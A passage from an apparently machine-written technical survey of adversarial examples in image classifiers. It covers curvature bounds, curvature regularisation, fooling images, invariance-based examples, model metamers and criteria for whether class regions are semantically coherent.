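Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derive a relation between curvature and distance for a classifier with two classes. It concerns the curvature of the loss at the image, not the curvature of the boundary. Let $\ell(x)$ be the loss, $g$ its gradient and $H$ its Hessian. The label changes when the loss reaches a threshold $t$, which is $\ln 2$ for cross-entropy, so the loss has to rise by $c = t - \ell(x)$. For a small change $r$,

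$$\ell(x + r) \approx \ell(x) + g^T r + \tfrac{1}{2} r^T H r.$$

If $r$ has length $\alpha$, the gradient term can add at most $\|g\|\alpha$. The second term can add at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\nu\alpha^2$, where $\nu$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$. The label can therefore change only if

$$\|g\|\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu\alpha^2 \ge c.$$

Solving for $\alpha$ gives a lower bound on the length of the minimal perturbation:

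$$\alpha \ge \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}} - 1\right).$$

With $\|g\| = 1$ and $c = 1$, the bound is 1 if the loss has no curvature. It falls to about 0.73 for $\nu = 1$, 0.36 for $\nu = 10$ and 0.13 for $\nu = 100$.

A step along the most curved direction $u$ gives an upper bound of the same form, with $|g^T u|$ in place of $\|g\|$. For example, if $|g^T u| = 0.5$ and $\nu = 10$, the upper bound is 0.40, close to the lower bound of 0.36. On CIFAR-10, the cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction averaged 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

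This alignment means most of the loss's curvature is along its gradient, so much of the curvature in the bound has little to do with how the boundary bends.

The bound also holds only if the quadratic approximation is accurate. For example, suppose a linear classifier with two classes and weights of length 1 gives an image a logit difference of 3, so the boundary is exactly 3 away. With cross-entropy, the loss at the image is about 0.049, the gradient has length 0.047 and $\nu$ is about 0.045. The formula gives a "lower bound" of about 4.4, which is larger than the true distance.

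Bounding the curvature everywhere removes this problem. If the second derivative of the logit difference $F$ along any direction is at most $\nu$ in absolute value at every point, the same formula with $c = F(x)$ and the gradient of $F$ gives a true lower bound. With more than two classes, we take the smallest bound over all competing labels.

*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) proposes training networks for this kind of guarantee. One version rewards a large certified radius, which is a distance from the input within which the label provably cannot change. Another, which takes less computation, penalises an upper bound on the curvature of the whole network. If no layer increases distances, this bound is the sum of the bounds for the layers. The boundary can be farther away than the certified radius, so a small radius does not prove that the boundary is close.

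### Training networks to have low curvature

Adversarial training could make a network robust by reducing curvature, or it could reduce curvature as a side effect. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks for low curvature without training them to label adversarial examples correctly. Their method, curvature regularisation (CURE), adds a penalty to the loss:

$$L_r = \|\nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x)\|^2.$$

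Here $z$ is the unit vector in the direction of the gradient's signs, and $h$ is the step length. The penalty is large if the gradient changes a lot over this step. They fine-tuned pretrained networks with this penalty for 20 epochs, then attacked them with projected gradient descent. In the table, the first figure in each pair is accuracy on unaltered images and the second is accuracy under attack. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers.

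| Network and data | Normal training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.9% / 0.0% | 81.2% / 36.3% | 79.4% / 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28×10, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% / 0.0% | 83.1% / 41.4% | 87.3% / 45.8% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 96.3% / 0.9% | 91.1% / 28.4% | 93% / 33% |

The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and 12 on SVHN. CURE achieved most of the robustness of adversarial training but considerably reduced accuracy on unperturbed images, by 13.7 percentage points for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

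A defence can appear to work because its gradients mislead the attack, even though adversarial examples remain nearby. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked for this on the WideResNet. Extending the attack from 20 to 100 steps reduced accuracy only from 41.4 to 41.1 per cent. Accuracy was 44.5 per cent under SPSA, an attack that does not use the network's gradients. The experiments predate AutoAttack, the combination of attacks behind the robustness ratings that Sun uses, so accuracy under the strongest current attacks may be lower.

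Anyone repeating the experiment also needs to check the scale of $h$, which reached 1.5, because it sets the distance over which bending is penalised. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that pixel values run from 0 to 255. On that scale, the step changes each CIFAR-10 coordinate by only about 0.03 grey levels. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, it would change each by about 7 levels, close to the size of the attack.

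CURE is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished networks because it acts on curvature directly. However, its penalty also depends on the length of the gradient. Multiplying the loss by one half cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing the class regions. Rescaling alone cannot make a network more robust, so CURE must have moved the boundary. It may have done so partly by making the scores change more slowly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that curvature fell and accuracy under attack rose during fine-tuning, but they do not report the length of the gradient.

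Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, address this problem by dividing the size of the Hessian by the size of the gradient:

$$C(x) = \frac{\|\nabla^2 \ell(x)\|}{\|\nabla \ell(x)\| + \varepsilon}.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. They call the result normalised curvature, and apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$, rescaling the loss doesn't change it. The lower bound above depends only on $\nu/\|g\|$ and $c/\|g\|$. The first ratio is essentially the normalised curvature, and the second is the distance to the boundary if the loss is linear. A network can therefore become more robust through a change in either ratio.

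Srinivas and colleagues penalise curvature layer by layer, which avoids computing the Hessian during training. For two one-dimensional layers, $f(x) = f_2(f_1(x))$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{f''}{f'} = \frac{f_1''}{f_1'} + \frac{f_2''}{f_2'}\, f_1'.$$

The bending of the second layer adds more to the total curvature when the first layer is steep. Keeping that total low requires limiting both the bending of the network's activation functions and the slopes of its other layers.

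For the activation function they use a smooth version of the ReLU:

$$s_0(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1 + e^{\beta x}}{2}.$$

As $\beta$ approaches zero, this function becomes the straight line $x/2$, and as $\beta$ grows, it approaches the ReLU. Training can adjust $\beta$ in each layer, and a penalty keeps it small. The convolutional and fully connected layers cannot stretch distances, and a second penalty limits how much the normalisation layers can stretch them.

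They report that, without adversarial training, these networks had much lower curvature than standard ones, similar accuracy on unaltered images and better resistance to adversarial examples. But the design does not isolate the effect of curvature, because limiting the slope of each layer also limits how fast the scores can change. Slower changes in the scores can by themselves keep the boundary farther from an image whose label scores well above the others.

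During adversarial training, networks often become better at resisting attacks on training images than on test images. Earlier work had found this problem, called robust overfitting, hard to prevent with standard regularisation. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely reduced it. This result concerns how well robustness carries over to new images when training already includes adversarial examples, so it does not show that curvature creates adversarial examples in ordinary networks.

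### Vulnerability without curvature

Curvature is not necessary for vulnerability, because small perturbations can change the labels of a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat. Suppose the classifier's logit difference has a weight of size 1 for each of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, and the image's label leads by 30. Moving every coordinate by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the lead reduces it by $3{,}072\,\epsilon$. The label therefore changes at $\epsilon \approx 0.0098$ on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 grey levels per coordinate.

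Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to this kind of linear behaviour, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues present their results as evidence for the opposite view, that more linear networks are more robust. The two explanations are compatible. In the lower bound, a loss with no curvature gives a distance of $c/\|g\|$, which can be tiny if the gradient is large, and curvature shortens this distance. Reducing the curvature can therefore make a network more robust but still leave it vulnerable.

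Tanay and Griffin object that the linear explanation overemphasizes the number of coordinates. If we enlarge an image by replacing each pixel with four copies and give each copy a quarter of the original weight, the score stays the same. The label still changes at the same $\epsilon$, even though the image has four times as many coordinates. Vulnerability depends on how the weights relate to the differences between the classes.

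Boundary tilting is a proposed explanation of vulnerability that does not require curvature. Suppose the images of one class are near (1, 0.01) and those of the other are near (−1, −0.01). The boundaries $x_1 = 0$ and $x_1 + 100x_2 = 0$ are both flat and separate the classes equally well, but the first is about 1 away from each group and the second only about 0.02 away. The second is closer because it gives a large weight to $x_2$, which varies very little between the classes, and this tilts the boundary until it almost passes through the data.

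Tanay and Griffin analyse this mechanism for linear classifiers. They measure the tilt as the angle between the classifier's boundary and the boundary halfway between the average images of the two classes. Vulnerability can grow without limit as the tilt increases, even if accuracy stays the same. They found that stronger regularisation reduced the vulnerability, so they attribute the most extreme cases to overfitting.

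The mechanism shows that flat boundaries can be extremely close to the data, but it is less clear how much of deep networks' vulnerability it explains. Even in the linear MNIST classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues, a heavy penalty on the weights only slightly more than doubled the average distortion, and it greatly reduced accuracy. A coordinate that varies little may also contain information that helps identify the class but that people do not use, in which case relying on it is not overfitting.

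*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) assumes that natural images lie close to a surface, called the image manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the input space. It proposes that the boundary moves close to this manifold early in training, then curves into shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. The shortest way across the boundary is to leave the manifold, which would explain why adversarial perturbations are small and look like noise.

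Shamir and colleagues support the model with experiments on artificial data and natural images, in which perturbations along the manifold behave very differently from perturbations that leave it. The result depends on how well an experiment can approximate the manifold.

The curvature measurements are also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the model. A dimple that puts an image on the correct side curves around that image, but the measured boundaries probably bulge towards images on average. However, that average covers thousands of directions, so there could still be dimples in the relatively few directions along the manifold.

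Another problem is that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter, whereas Shamir and colleagues argue that it mainly deepens the dimples. A parabolic dimple of depth $D$ and half-width $W$ has a curvature of $2D/W^2$ at its centre, so a dimple five times deeper at the same width is five times more curved. It would have to be about 2.2 times as wide to keep the same curvature, and wider still to become flatter.

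### Correlation and intervention

The findings about shared curved directions, adversarial subspaces and the differences between standard and robust classifiers are correlational, because they describe already trained networks. A network that responds to only a few directions would produce several of the same patterns whether or not curvature causes vulnerability. Fine-tuning on adversarial examples is an intervention, but it flattens the boundary and moves it away from the data at the same time, so it does not show that one change causes the other.

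CURE and low-curvature networks are the best evidence that curvature plays a causal role in vulnerability, because their training targets curvature and improves robustness without using adversarial examples. They support the idea that making a network's response more linear near images can improve robustness, but they do not establish that the bending of the decision boundary causes adversarial examples. Both methods act on the loss or the layers, so they can also change the gradient.

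A more direct test would be to train networks that have the same accuracy and the same ratio of logit difference to gradient length at each image, but different boundary curvatures. If a strong attack still found boundaries closer to the images in the networks with more curved boundaries, the difference in distance would be hard to attribute to the gradient.

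## How to find out what else lies in a class region

Accuracy on test images describes only a small part of a class region, as do distances and curvatures measured near photographs. A greyscale MNIST picture has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so there are about $10^{1888}$ different pictures. The classifier divides them among ten labels, so the largest region contains at least $10^{1887}$ pictures. The test set contains 10,000, all of them handwritten digits like those in the training set.

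Researchers explore the rest of a region by adjusting random noise to raise the network's confidence in a label, changing a photograph as much as possible while keeping the network's output fixed, or building new inputs that produce the same internal activations as a photograph.

### Images evolved from noise

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for confidently classified images with an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a collection of images through random changes and selection. It keeps the best image found so far for each label and works as follows:

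1. Pick an image from the collection and change it at random.
2. Run the network on the changed image.
3. If the network is more confident in some label than it was for that label's best image so far, replace that image with the new one.
4. Repeat for thousands of generations.

The images were encoded in two ways. The direct encoding stores every pixel value separately and starts from random noise. The indirect encoding uses a small auxiliary network to compute each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical or repeating patterns.

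On a LeNet trained on MNIST, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99 per cent within 200 generations, and the images did not look like digits. On an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the direct encoding reached a median of only 21.59 per cent after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99 per cent confidence. The indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations, similar to the network's confidence in natural images. Gradient ascent on the pixels also produced mostly unrecognisable images, with a confidence of 99.99 per cent. Because the choice of encoding can change the result this much, a failed search is weak evidence that a region contains no such images.

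The patterned images often contained features distinctive of their class. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images repeated one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune infer that the network relies more on small and medium-sized features than on an object's overall structure.

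Several networks share some of these features. Two AlexNets that differed only in their initial weights gave the same label to 64 per cent of the patterned images, but both were at least 99 per cent confident about only 6 per cent. AlexNet agreed with GoogLeNet on about a fifth of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, far more than the 0.1 per cent expected from random guesses among 1,000 labels.

Retraining the network with an added class for fooling images worked better on ImageNet than on MNIST. On MNIST, an evolutionary algorithm still found unrecognisable images with 99.99 per cent confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the indirect encoding into the new class. It had learned to detect that encoding's style, so its region for "starfish"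 may still contain unrecognisable images of other kinds.

### Confidence far from the data

Some unrecognisable inputs need no search at all. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a ReLU network becomes almost certain of some label along nearly every straight line out from the origin. The argument has three steps:

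1. Multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, so that $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a ray.
2. The network has finitely many linear cells, all of them convex. A ray that leaves a convex cell cannot return to it, so from some point on the ray stays in a single cell.
3. In that cell, every score changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows. The score that rises fastest pulls further and further ahead, and the softmax probability of its label approaches 1.

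Suppose two labels have scores $2\alpha + 1$ and $1.5\alpha + 3$ in the last cell. They tie at $\alpha = 4$. At $\alpha = 20$ the first label leads by 8, which gives it a probability of 99.97 per cent.

The proof requires each label's score to have a different gradient in that cell, which is very likely in trained networks. The theorem also applies to adversarially trained ReLU networks, because adversarial training changes the weights but leaves the network linear within each cell.

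Valid images have bounded pixel values, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise by an increasing factor $\alpha$ until the network was 99.9 per cent confident. The median factor was 1.5 on MNIST, 8.1 on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 on SVHN. They then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. On each dataset, the network was still more than 95 per cent confident on at least 98.7 per cent of the resulting images.

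These are a narrow kind of valid image. If the noise is uniform between 0 and 1, multiplying it by 8.1 pushes about 88 per cent of the values to the maximum, which leaves a nearly white picture with darker specks.

Hein and colleagues also tried to remove this confidence through training. One method adds noise images to the training data and penalises confidence in any label for them. The other, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), searches near each noise image for the input where the network's confidence is highest, then penalises the confidence there. The table gives the average confidence in the top label for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where 10 per cent is the lowest possible value.

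| Inputs | Ordinary training | Training on noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise after a search for high confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial examples | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |

After training on noise, the network would no longer seem confident about static if tested only on random samples, but a search found nearby inputs that it classified confidently. ACET removed most of these without increasing the test error, though the static still belongs to some class region.

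### Different pictures with the same scores

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) study invariance-based adversarial examples, the opposite of ordinary ones. The input is changed so that a person would label it differently, but the network's output stays the same.

Such examples have been constructed with an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards. The classifier converts an image into a list of as many numbers as the image has pixel values, uses 1,000 of them as class scores and ignores the rest when it chooses a label. Combining the scores of one image with the ignored numbers of another and running the network backwards produced a picture that looked like the second image but had exactly the first image's probabilities for all 1,000 labels.

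The classifier's error rate was 29.5 per cent, close to VGG-19's 28.7 per cent, so poor accuracy does not explain the result. A ResNet-152 cannot be run backwards, so Jacobsen and colleagues used gradient descent to match the scores approximately and obtained similar pictures.

They also trained a network on a task with a known correct answer: telling apart points on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 10 in 100 dimensions. The network classified all the points correctly, yet they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. They attribute this to cross-entropy, which doesn't train a network to use every feature relevant to the label once a few features predict it well.

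A network that reduces many coordinates to a few scores is unavoidably insensitive to some changes in its input. A linear classifier with 150,528 inputs and 1,000 labels has at least 149,528 independent directions in which no score changes. The networks of Jacobsen and colleagues are concerning because changes that left the scores the same could replace the visible object.

### Moving along a level set

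Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, developed a method for ordinary networks that needs only gradients. A level set consists of all inputs for which the network has the same confidence in a given label. Their level-set traversal starts from a source image $x_s$, such as a goose, and moves towards a target image $x_t$ of another class, such as a Scottish terrier:

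1. At the current image $x$, compute the difference $\Delta x = x_t - x$.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss for the source's label.
3. Remove the part of $\Delta x$ that lies along the gradient, and scale the rest by a step size $\eta$:

$$\Delta x_\perp = \eta\left(\Delta x - \frac{g \cdot \Delta x}{\|g\|^2}\, g\right).$$

4. Add a small correction against the gradient, with a limit on the change to each pixel value. This restores any confidence that the step loses because the level set is curved. A moving average smooths the correction from one step to the next.
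5. If confidence in the source's label has fallen by more than a chosen amount $\delta$ since the start, stop and return the previous image. Otherwise, repeat from the new image, up to a fixed number of steps.

If the target is 3 units to the right and 4 units up, and the gradient points up, the method moves only to the right and never gets closer than 4 units. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, the method leaves much less of the distance uncovered, because a direction unrelated to the gradient typically has only about 0.26 per cent of its length along the gradient. The uncovered part grows as the gradient turns along the way, but the method can still get very close to the target.

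Balasubramanian and colleagues ran the method on about 1,000 source photographs from ImageNet, with five targets for each. They measured the networks' confidence in the source's label along the straight line from each source to its final image, and across triangles formed by a source and two of its final images. DeiT-S is a vision transformer. The adversarially trained networks had been trained on images with each pixel value changed by up to four grey levels.

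| Network | Typical difference from target, in grey levels | Confidence at source | Mean confidence on straight lines | Share of triangle within 0.1 of source confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 2 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 51% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 7 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 79% |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 3 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 67% |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 12 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 43% |

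For the ordinary ResNet-50, the final images were almost indistinguishable from the targets, and confidence in the source's label hardly changed along the line. A picture can turn from a goose into a terrier while the network still labels it a goose with almost full confidence.

The final image is also an ordinary adversarial example, a terrier photograph with a faint pattern, but the classifier stays confident in the goose class along the straight line back to the goose. Balasubramanian and colleagues also made adversarial examples with standard targeted attacks and drew lines from them to real images of the target class. Over 1,000 pairs, the median confidence fell almost to zero partway along, which agrees with the high loss barriers that Vrabel and colleagues found. The traversal selects unusual members of the region, which Vrabel and colleagues call pathological.

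Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the high-confidence region as having a star-like substructure, with one arm from the source towards each target. A set is star-shaped if it contains the straight segment from one central point to every other point in the set. They tested only segments to images that the traversal produced, so their results support the arms but not a star shape for the whole region. Confidence drops quickly just beyond each final image, so the arms end close to the targets.

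The triangles test whether the region extends between the arms, but the percentages probably overstate how much it does. They come from 66 evenly spaced points per triangle. If the grid includes the edges, 21 of these points lie on the two arms. If all 21 had high confidence, the share of high-confidence points among the other 45 would be about 28 per cent for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 69 per cent for the adversarially trained one.

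### Large changes after adversarial training

Adversarial training reduced this insensitivity in one respect, because the final images stayed further from their targets and some showed visible traces of the source. But in the ResNet-50 it also enlarged the part of the triangle where the network stayed confident. For DeiT-S, the effect depends on the tolerance. The adversarially trained version had a smaller share of the triangle within 0.1 of the source's confidence, but a slightly larger share within 0.3 (76 against 73 per cent). The evidence that adversarial training enlarges confident regions between the arms therefore comes mainly from the ResNet-50.

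*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports a related problem at shorter distances. Classifiers trained to withstand all perturbations up to a certain size were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones. Under such training, a classifier must give the same label throughout a ball around each image, even if the ball contains pictures that a person would label differently.

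Balasubramanian and colleagues describe an MNIST case from a 2020 paper by Tramèr and others. A defence with a certified accuracy of 87 per cent guaranteed that no change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could alter the label. Changes within that limit can turn one digit into another, and the network agreed with people on only 60 per cent of images altered in this way.

### Matching a photograph's activations

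A network can give two images the same label for different reasons, so a stricter test also compares the activations they produce inside the network. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) synthesised inputs that produce nearly the same activations as a natural image at a chosen layer. They call these inputs model metamers, after the term for physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart.

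The synthesis starts from white noise and uses gradient descent to bring the image's activations at one layer closer to the photograph's. Matching one layer also matches every later layer, so a successful metamer has almost the same class scores as the photograph. Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if, on three measures, its activations matched the photograph's far better than those of random pairs of natural images match each other. They also required the network to give it the photograph's label, so every accepted metamer is in the photograph's class region.

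People then sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories, where guessing gives 6.25 per cent correct. For all ten standard networks, people's accuracy was lower for metamers from later layers and close to chance for the last layers. The networks recognised the metamers as accurately as the photographs. People's mistakes on late-layer metamers had no reliable pattern, and many of these images looked like noise.

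The same happened with networks trained without labels and with networks trained to rely less on texture. Feather and colleagues also tested two speech-recognition networks. People had to pick the right word out of 793, and their recognition again dropped sharply at late layers. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies the method to networks that process graphs.

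Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise in every image network that Feather and colleagues tried, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this benefit. Many metamers from late layers were still hard to recognise. More robust networks also did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Across 26 image networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but this mostly reflected the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, it was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

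### Vision transformers and image-text models

In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) compared convolutional networks with vision transformers. They also made metamers for several networks at once by switching networks every few optimisation steps. About 25 other networks then classified the results.

Metamers from the late layers of single networks were unrecognisable, as in the earlier work. Groups of convolutional networks produced recognisable metamers, with or without adversarial training, but groups of ordinary transformers did not. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking pictures that other networks often failed to recognise. Networks scored how recognisable the images were, so these results do not measure human recognition. A metamer for several networks also has to work for all of them,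 which excludes many of the strange images that would work for only one.

CLIP, a model from OpenAI that links pictures with text, converts images and descriptions into lists of 512 numbers. It can classify a picture by choosing the description with the most similar list. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, generated pictures to match a description. When they optimised the pixels directly, the results looked like noise. When they built the picture from layers of different resolution, the results looked natural:

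$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_r \operatorname{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big).$$

Each $P_r$ is an adjustable image of $r$ by $r$ pixels, enlarged to 224 by 224, with $r$ ranging from 1 to 224. The hyperbolic tangent keeps the pixel values in the valid range. Changing one pixel of a coarse layer changes a large patch of the picture, so the optimiser can form broad shapes instead of relying on fine patterns.

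The same model therefore matches both noise-like and natural-looking pictures to the same description. Fort and Whitaker also discouraged written text in the pictures, because CLIP could otherwise match the description to a picture that spells out its words.

In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) examined six newer models that answer questions about pictures. Blurring the part of a picture that mattered to the question barely changed the model's next-token probabilities on 40 to 97 per cent of samples, depending on the model and benchmark. On those samples, the most likely token changed 2 to 11 per cent of the time.

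A linear classifier applied to the output of each model's vision component could still tell blurred pictures from clean ones with 72 to 79 per cent accuracy, so much of the insensitivity arises after that component. The pictures came from benchmarks and were not optimised to produce the effect, so the percentages show how common it is on such questions. Not every case is a mistake, because the model may be able to answer correctly from the rest of the picture or the wording of the question.

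### How much of the region unusual images fill

An optimiser searches for extreme inputs, so its success shows that a region contains unusual inputs but not how common they are. The CIFAR-10 network trained on noise had low confidence on random noise but high confidence on inputs found by searching nearby. Neither result measures how much of its "frog" region is static.

The share of unrecognisable inputs in a class region also depends on how we sample. If every valid array of pixels is equally likely, static makes up almost all of any sizeable region, whereas a sample drawn only from photographs contains none. The percentage therefore means little unless we know which distribution the inputs were drawn from.

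Even with a distribution fixed, simple random sampling may never reach the rare inputs with unusual outputs. *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (2023) presents a sampler that estimates how often each output value occurs over the entire input space. It adapts the Wang–Landau method from physics, which steers away from output values it has already visited often. Changing pixels at random would leave the sampler stuck among unrecognisable inputs, so it uses the network's gradients to choose each change. People still have to judge what the sampled images show.

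### How the search affects what the images look like

Every synthesis method has an image prior, a preference for some kinds of image over others, which can come from an explicit penalty or from the way the method represents images. When Fort and Whitaker added random shifts, pixel noise and several CLIP models to plain pixel optimisation, the pictures gained some structure but did not look natural without the layers of different resolution. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) adopts their layered approach because unconstrained optimisation can exploit the quirks of one model and produce images that transfer poorly to others.

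A natural-looking result is weak evidence that a region contains mostly natural images, because the prior may have excluded the rest. To test how much a prior alone can achieve, Feather and colleagues added a smoothness penalty when synthesising metamers for an ordinary AlexNet. People recognised more of the metamers with the penalty than without it, but they recognised even more from an adversarially trained network that had no penalty. Smoothness alone therefore did not explain the benefit of adversarial training.

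To compare two networks, we need to use the same starting noise, prior and optimiser for both, and check that the searches succeeded equally well. The results also depend on how people judge the images. Feather and colleagues note that asking people to choose among 16 categories inflates recognition, since even a badly distorted picture can let them guess better than chance. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune found that some of their images began to resemble the class once the viewer knew its name, so viewers should name what they see before they learn the label.

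## Whether a class region is a semantically coherent set

To call a class region semantically coherent is to make several claims, including that every image in it looks like the class, that it contains all real examples of the class, and that a slight change to an example does not take it outside the region. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Unrecognisable images in the region for "starfish" show that the first claim is false for that region, but they do not show whether the other two are true.

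### Four checks for coherence

Let $R$ be the part of a class region that lies within the inputs we choose to consider, and let $M$ be the set of inputs that people would describe with that class's label. People disagree about unclear pictures, so an experimenter has to decide how many viewers must agree for an input to belong to $M$, such as three in four.

| Check | Question | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
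| Purity | Do all members of the region look like the class? | Draw or synthesise inputs with the label and ask people to name them |
| Coverage | Do all true members fall inside the region? | Count how many photographs of the class get the right label |
| Stability | Do small changes that keep the meaning keep the label? | Search for small changes that alter the label, then ask people whether the meaning changed |
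| Betweenness | Does what lies between two members belong? | Follow a path between two members and compare the classifier's labels with people's |

Purity means $R \subseteq M$ and coverage means $M \subseteq R$. Each is easy to achieve without the other. If a classifier labels every input "cat", its region covers all cats, and no change to a cat picture can alter the label. The region is also convex, but it contains every input that is not a cat. A tiny ball of images around one cat photograph is pure, but it leaves out nearly every other cat.

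Stability overlaps with coverage. If people still see a cat in an altered picture that the classifier labels "frog", the picture belongs to the cat class but lies outside the classifier's cat region. The two need separate tests because accuracy is an average over photographs, while stability depends on the worst small change to each one. Paiton and colleagues examined a ResNet-50 with ordinary training that was accurate on test images, yet a small, well-chosen change altered the label of every image they examined.

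Which images lie between two others depends on the path. Even if $R$ and $M$ were identical, the straight line in input space between two cat photographs would pass through double exposures that many people would not call a picture of a cat. A coherent region can therefore fail a straight-line test on pixels. A sequence of pictures of a cat slowly turning its head would be a fairer path to test, and a straight line in a suitable feature space might be too.

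### Connectedness is neither necessary nor sufficient

Suppose a dataset uses the label "bat" for both the flying animal and the wooden club, and each picture shows one object on a plain background. A classifier's "bat" region could consist of two separate pieces, one containing all the animals and the other all the clubs, with nothing else in either. The region would pass the purity and coverage checks despite being disconnected. Joining the pieces would mean adding pictures that show neither kind of bat.

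The two groups are separate only if each image is restricted to a single object. Otherwise, a film in which someone carries a club into view before the animal flies off would join them through frames that all show a bat. A class can also form two groups without its name having two meanings. The handwritten 1s that Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein tilted to either side do so under one clear description.

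A class region can also be connected without being semantically coherent, because it can be joined through inputs that people would reject. Fawzi and colleagues connected photographs to random noise with the same predicted label, and Vrabel and colleagues connected a real golf ball to a revolver altered to be classified as one. More generally, attaching a patch of static to any pure, connected region by a very thin tube would leave the region connected but no longer pure. Cutting the tube would disconnect the region while removing almost none of its members.

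### Regions that follow the class near real images

One view is that class regions are coherent around real images and faulty only in a few directions. High test accuracy supports this view, as does the finding that random noise has to be much larger than a minimal perturbation to change a label. Fawzi and colleagues also found that ordinary differences between images lie almost entirely outside the subspace where the boundary is most curved, which suggests that these differences are rarely in the sensitive directions. If this view is right, a classifier will rarely be given an adversarial example unless somebody searches for one.

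The main difficulty is deciding whether the class boundary is close to an image in only a "few" directions. Paiton and colleagues found 50 such directions around each CIFAR-10 image, and there may be many more. People can accept this finding and still disagree about whether a class region is semantically coherent, because the count does not show how often an ordinary change to a picture follows one of these directions.

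Short video clips could test whether a classifier's labels stay stable under ordinary variation. People would first confirm that the object stays the same from frame to frame. The experimenter would then count how often the label changes and measure how much of the difference between frames lies in directions where the decision boundary is close. If the label almost never changed, the errors just across the boundary would matter mainly when someone exploits them. Frequent changes would mean that the class regions are unstable even under ordinary variation.

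### Regions that contain what people reject

On a less favourable view, class regions are connected but not coherent, because they contain inputs that no person would put in the class. This failure of purity does not depend on small perturbations. Examples include noise-like images that networks classify with almost complete confidence, metamers that people cannot recognise, and an image of a terrier that a network labels "goose" with nearly the same confidence as a photograph of a goose.

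The best argument against counting a digit label for static as an error is that the classifier has no "none of these" option. People asked to choose among ten digits for a patch of static would also have to pick one. The label would then result from the task and be weak evidence of what the network has learned about digits. High confidence weakens this argument, because a person picking a digit at random would not claim to be 99.99 per cent sure.

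We can test the defence by shrinking the region to inputs that the classifier assigns to the class with confidence above a threshold, set low enough to keep most photographs of the class. We would then search the smaller region with several independent methods, each using a different image prior, and ask people to name the results without seeing the label. If the searches kept returning recognisable members of the class, the forced choice would explain most of the problem. If they still found static, the region would lack purity even when the classifier can decline to answer.

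### Predictive features that people do not use

Images that a classifier assigns to a class but people do not may still have something in common with that class. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose that images contain patterns that predict the class but that people do not notice, and that networks learn these patterns because they help reduce the training error.

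For two classes with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, they define a feature as a function $f$ that turns an image into a number. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0,$$

and robustly useful if this remains true after the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$ of each image:

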